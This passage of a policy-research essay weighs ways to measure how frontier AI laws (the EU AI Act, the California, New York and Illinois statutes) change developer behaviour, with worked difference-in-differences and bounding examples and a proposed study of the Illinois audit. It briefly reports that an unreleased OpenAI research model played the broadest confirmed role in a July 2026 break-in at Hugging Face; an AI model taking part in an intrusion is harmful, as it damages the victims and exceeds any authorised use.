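Comparisons based on product features that companies switch on or off by region do well on most of the tests. A chatbot that has memory in Nevada but not in Germany runs on the same model in both places, and a researcher can observe as many users or test conversations as the budget allows. But companies make few of these decisions, and they do not choose at random which features to withhold. The comparison can show how a rule affects what people can use and what they do with it. Like a comparison based on a delayed European release, it cannot show whether the rule changed the model's training or testing, because both regions get the same model.

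Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. Rules about products might not reach these versions, but comparing them with the public ones would not isolate the effect of regulation. A company has less need for refusals when the users are its own employees, so the two versions would differ even if no law existed.

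The California and New York laws also cover models that a developer uses extensively in-house, although Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively". Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models is disputed. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, tests four readings under which it would against several objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they never released it. She cites a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

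Even if some in-house models were exempt, outsiders could not study them because outsiders do not know which models a company has. Kwon and Casper add that a company can modify an internal model continuously, without the separate releases a researcher would need for a before-and-after comparison.

A developer's own record is free of the rule's influence for the period before the company expected the rule. Celli and colleagues used forecasts from past data to study car thefts in Buenos Aires, where some blocks received police protection after a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in 1994. Thieves might have moved to nearby blocks or avoided those too, so it was hard to tell which blocks were unaffected. The researchers conclude that forecasts from past data remain useful when nobody knows where a spillover ends, and that control groups are informative if unaffected ones exist.

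The simulations used only five earlier periods for each forecast, and a frontier developer could supply five earlier releases. But each simulation had 200 treated counties, so errors in individual forecasts could largely cancel out. With only five developers, the errors would not, especially if the same surprise affected all five.

The table applies the tests to every candidate. Two candidates need a longer explanation: duties found in only one regime, and companies ranked by their sales in the strict market.

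| Candidate | Free of the rule's influence? | Comparable? | Enough units? | Effect it could identify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers that sell in neither the EU nor the US | Partly; norms and copied models reach them | Poorly; other rules, weaker models | A handful | All frontier rules together |
| Developers just below a threshold | Partly; the EU's threshold is lower | Better near the line, unless companies aim to stay below it | Very few near the line | What the state laws add, or the additional duties on large developers |
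| Companies that declined the Code | No; the AI Act binds them | Doubtful; they had reasons to refuse | One major developer | Signing the Code |
| Features switched by region | Often | Yes; same model | Many users, few companies | Access and use |
| Duties found in only one regime | Partly; the same staff may handle other duties | Yes, for changes across the whole company | Several duties in about five companies | One duty, on top of all the other rules |
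| Models kept in-house | No in the states; disputed in the EU | Poorly; different users and safeguards | Unknown | None that outsiders can measure |
| A developer's own past | Yes, before anyone expected the rule | Only if the old trend would have continued | Few releases | The full effect on that developer, mixed with other events |
| Companies ranked by sales in the strict market | Partly; small sellers may comply fully | Only if nothing else hit the most exposed companies | Few frontier developers, many users of AI | The difference between more and less exposed companies |

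No comparison group passes every test. Regional features come closest, but only for questions about access and use. For questions about how developers build and test their models, the best remaining comparisons are with a company's own past and its other duties.

### Comparing duties within one company

A researcher can compare a company's duties with one another instead of comparing companies or places. Suppose a new law requires an outside audit of some duties but not others. Suppose also that a developer completed 70 percent of the required steps on time for both sets of duties before the law, and that it now completes 90 percent for the audited duties and 78 percent for the others. The difference-in-differences estimate is the gain for the audited duties minus the gain for the others, 20 − 8, or 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that improved compliance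 throughout the company, such as a larger budget or a new head of safety.

A comparison can separate one law's effect from another's only if the duty is specific to one regime, and few duties are. New York and Illinois will both require incident reports within 72 hours, and the EU's Code already allows only two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. All three state laws call for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. That leaves harmful manipulation, which only the EU's Code covers, and the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit duty as the first of its kind in the United States.

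Even the Illinois audit has a close counterpart in Europe. According to METR, signatories of the Code should use independent evaluators for each new frontier model and then at least every six months for their most capable ones, with an exception for models that are similarly safe to earlier ones. These evaluators test the model, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures, so a researcher would have to distinguish between the two.

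Shared duties can still help measure a spillover. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027. If a developer starts reporting to California within 72 hours that month, California's own law cannot explain the change. Californian officials could check this in their files, provided that enough incidents occurred and the developer had not already sped up for the EU.

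The main weakness of comparing duties is that the same people often work on several of them. If the audit makes employees more careful with everything, part of the 8-point rise in the unaudited duties is a spillover from the audit, and the estimate of 12 is too low. If the company moves employees from unaudited duties to audited ones, the unaudited duties would have improved by more than 8 points without the law, and the estimate is too high.

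Adding a company without the audit would turn this into a triple difference. De Nicolò and colleagues show that a triple difference identifies neither the law's effect nor the spillover when the spillover reaches a comparison group.

### Comparing companies by exposure

When a rule affects every company, researchers can still compare companies that it affects more with those that it affects less. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, did this for the GDPR with data on companies in 61 countries. They had no data on each company's EU sales, so they used the share of output that the company's industry in its country sold to the EU. They took the shares from 2010, before the GDPR could have changed them, and tested whether companies with higher shares did worse from 2018 onwards.

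The method is valid only if nothing else affected the most exposed companies at the same time. Chen and colleagues made this more plausible by comparing companies in the same country, broad industry and year. They also repeated the analysis with false start dates and found no sign of earlier trends that could explain the result. They estimated that the GDPR reduced exposed companies' profits by 8 percent and their sales by 2 percent. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, but there was no statistically significant effect on large ones such as Google and Microsoft.

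Profits suit this method because many of the costs of a privacy law grow with the amount of European business. Testing a frontier model does not scale this way. Suppose four developers earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of their revenue in the EU, each tests its single worldwide model to satisfy the EU, and the share of models that each one tests rises by 40 points. Any European sales were enough to produce the full effect, so a researcher who plotted the increase against the revenue share would find a flat line and might wrongly conclude that the EU had no influence. This is the main reason the method fails for frontier developers.

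Fines can also weaken the link between EU sales and compliance. Chen and colleagues point out that the GDPR's fines depend on worldwide revenue, so companies have a reason to comply even if they earn most of their money elsewhere. The AI Act's largest fines do too. For example, two developers with $10 billion each in worldwide revenue could both face a $300 million fine. If one earns $500 million in the EU and the other $5 billion, the fine is 60 percent of the first developer's EU revenue and 6 percent of the second's. The first developer risks more for each dollar it earns in the EU, although it could also leave more easily.

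A wrong measure of exposure can also hide contamination. In the simulations by Celli and colleagues, spillovers passed between counties that shared a border, but the researcher classified counties by the distance between their centres. Some counties that the policy had affected were therefore counted as unaffected controls. Classifying AI developers by revenue share could cause the same error if compliance depended on something else, such as where a developer hoped to sell next year.

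Exposure designs are more promising for companies that build products on frontier models, because there are many such companies and they can often make separate versions for Europe. A study could test, for example, whether hiring software companies with more European customers added more human oversight. It would provide little evidence about the developers of the underlying models.

### What a contaminated comparison still yields

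A researcher who knows that the control group is contaminated can still calculate a range for the true effect. In the running example with s = 0.5, the law adds 30 points in A and the trend adds 10, but the researcher sees only the total changes, from 40 to 80 percent in A and from 40 to 65 percent in B. With T for the law's effect on A, U for the spillover onto B and g for the common trend,

change in A = g + T = 40

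change in B = g + U = 25

difference-in-differences = T − U = 15

If the spillover is not negative, T is at least 15. If the trend is not negative, T is at most 40, because the change in A includes the whole of the law's effect. Therefore

15 ≤ T ≤ 40

and the true value of 30 lies inside the range. If the spillover is also no larger than the law's effect on A, the lower bound cannot fall below zero.

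The range is 40 − 15 = 25 points wide, which equals the change in B. This holds in general, since (g + T) − (T − U) = g + U. A researcher can therefore tell from the control group alone how informative the comparison will be. If none of the effect had reached B, B's share would have risen by only 10 points and the range would be 30 to 40. Under single global compliance, B's share would have risen by 40 points and the range would be 0 to 40.

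Better knowledge of the trend narrows the range. If records from before the law suggested that testing would have risen by between 5 and 15 points anyway, the law's effect would lie between 25 and 35 points. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences (2015)* develops bounds for a related problem, in which the share of the control group that receives the treatment changes between the two periods. It uses the known minimum and maximum of some outcomes, such as percentages, to limit how large or small the effect could be.

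The bounds depend on the two assumptions. The lower bound fails if the law reduces testing in B, for example by drawing scarce evaluators away from models sold there. The upper bound fails if testing would have declined without the law. Suppose competition would have cut the share of tested models by 20 points, and the law added 30. The share in A would rise by only 10 points, and a researcher who took 10 as the upper bound would miss two-thirds of the effect. The upper bound also fails if companies responded to the law before the researcher's baseline period.

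Spillovers among the treated companies change what T means. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments (2017)* shows that when treated units affect one another, a simple comparison with untreated units can overstate or understate the effect of each unit's own treatment. OpenAI may respond both to its own duties under SB 53 and to Anthropic's response to the same law. The range then covers both influences combined, so a researcher should not present it as the effect of regulating OpenAI alone.

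### Is the worldwide effect the right target?

Someone worried about catastrophes may think all these comparisons measure the wrong thing. Harm can cross borders, so the important question is how much a rule reduces risk everywhere. The difference between two places, or between two duties, leaves out any benefit they share.

People should care about a law's worldwide effect, but that effect depends on what other jurisdictions do. Tagawa asks researchers to specify the counterfactual first, which could be a world where one group never adopts the policy while the others still do, or a world where nobody adopts it. Suppose the EU and California both have testing laws, and either law alone would be enough to raise testing everywhere from 50 to 80 percent. Repealing one would change nothing, but repealing both would reduce testing by 30 percentage points. Each law's worldwide effect is therefore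 zero if the other stays in force and 30 points if it doesn't.

Even a correct estimate of the worldwide effect may not apply to the next law. Fiorini and colleagues note that the sum of direct and spillover effects is specific to who adopted the policy and when. An estimate from 2026, when California's was the only state frontier law in force, might be a poor guide to a fourth law in 2029. A worldwide total also cannot show which part of a law worked. A legislator deciding whether to include an audit needs to know what audits add, and comparing audited with unaudited duties addresses that directly.

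The objection does rule out the common shortcut of adding up the differences between places to get the worldwide effect, because taking each difference subtracts the spillover. It is better to report a range for both quantities. In the running example, T is 40 − g and U is 25 − g, so the average effect across A and B is 32.5 − g. The assumptions limit g to between 0 and 25, which puts the average effect between 7.5 and 32.5 points. The true figure is 22.5. The range is wide, but it shows that the average effect could be more than twice the difference-in-differences estimate of 15.

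### A test case: the Illinois audit

The Illinois audit duty, which begins on 1 January 2028, is the best chance under current laws to study a single duty. Researchers have about a year to prepare.

Nevada cannot serve as the control group, because the auditor examines the whole company, not just its business in Illinois. Smaller frontier developers cannot either, because they do not need a framework and so have no equivalent promises to compare.

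A company that becomes a large developer after 2028 will have 90 days before its audit duty begins. For example, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in 2028 will become a large developer on 1 January 2029 and will need an auditor from about 1 April. For those three months it will have a framework but no audit. That period is too short for a useful comparison, especially because the company will already be preparing for the auditor.

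Comparing audited duties with unaudited ones is more promising. The audit covers only the section of the law that requires the framework, the reports on new models and the summaries of risks from internal use, not the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. Incident reports are a poor control, though, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor will check whether the company followed its framework. The whistleblower rules are less connected to the audited duties. They include an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

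The EU's rules supply other controls. Promises about harmful manipulation, a risk the Illinois law does not cover, may be in the same document as the audited promises, and the same team may carry them out. They are therefore very similar to the audited promises, but also very likely to improve along with them. The audit is less likely to affect a copyright policy, but a different department probably handles that policy, so it may have been on a different trend already. A researcher should use several of these controls and check whether the estimate grows as the controls get further from the audit. That pattern would suggest a positive spillover onto the nearest controls, although different trends could also produce it.

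Suppose the results match the invented figures above, with a rise of 20 points for audited duties and 8 for unaudited ones. If the audit did not harm compliance with the unaudited duties, and compliance would not have declined without it, the audit raised compliance with the audited duties by 12 to 20 points. This would be the effect of adding an audit for companies that California, New York and the EU already regulate. Congress could use that estimate, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing such audits, but it would not measure whether the models had become safer.

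These comparisons will not work without records from before 2028. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence for later decisions, and collecting a baseline for the audit would be a cheap example. Collection should start as early as possible. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explained the audit duty to companies in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* the same month the governor signed the law. Companies could have expected an audit even earlier, because in June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues mentioned bills in Illinois and New York that included annual third-party audits. A study that used only the last months of 2027 as its baseline would probably measure companies that had already prepared for the audit. It would also include any late changes made to comply with EU rules, whose grace period for older models ends in August 2027.

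For each developer, the baseline should record which steps its framework required for each new model and whether the developer completed them before release. It should also record whether the developer published changes to its framework on time, and what outside evaluators did. The record of outside evaluation matters because some companies may already be close to the Illinois standard. Anthropic, for example, has committed to third-party audits, so the law may change less there than at xAI.

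Researchers also need dated copies of every framework, because a company can improve its score by promising less. Suppose a framework contains 20 promises and the company keeps 14 of them, or 70 percent. Before the audit, it deletes five of the six promises it has been breaking. It now keeps 14 of 15, or 93 percent, without changing anything it does. To avoid counting this as a success, a researcher should measure each company against the framework it had in 2026 as well as the current one.

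The audit will also change how violations are found. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move away from relying on developers' own documents and towards independent verification. If an auditor finds ten violations in 2028 and the company had reported two in 2027, compliance may have worsened, or the auditor may have looked harder. A trial audit in 2027, using the same checklist as the real one, would make the two years comparable. A developer would have to agree to it, since outside researchers have no right to see its internal records.

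Some of the evidence will remain secret. Illinois exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and unredacted audit reports from its freedom of information law, and the state's first public report, due by January 2029, will contain only anonymous incident totals. However, developers must keep for five years any information they redact from documents published under the state's AI law, and must keep full audit reports for at least that long. Researchers who later gained access to these records could fill in part of the baseline, but not steps that nobody wrote down at the time.

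Congress might still block the audit before it begins. The same records would then show whether developers that had started preparing for the audit kept or dropped their new procedures.
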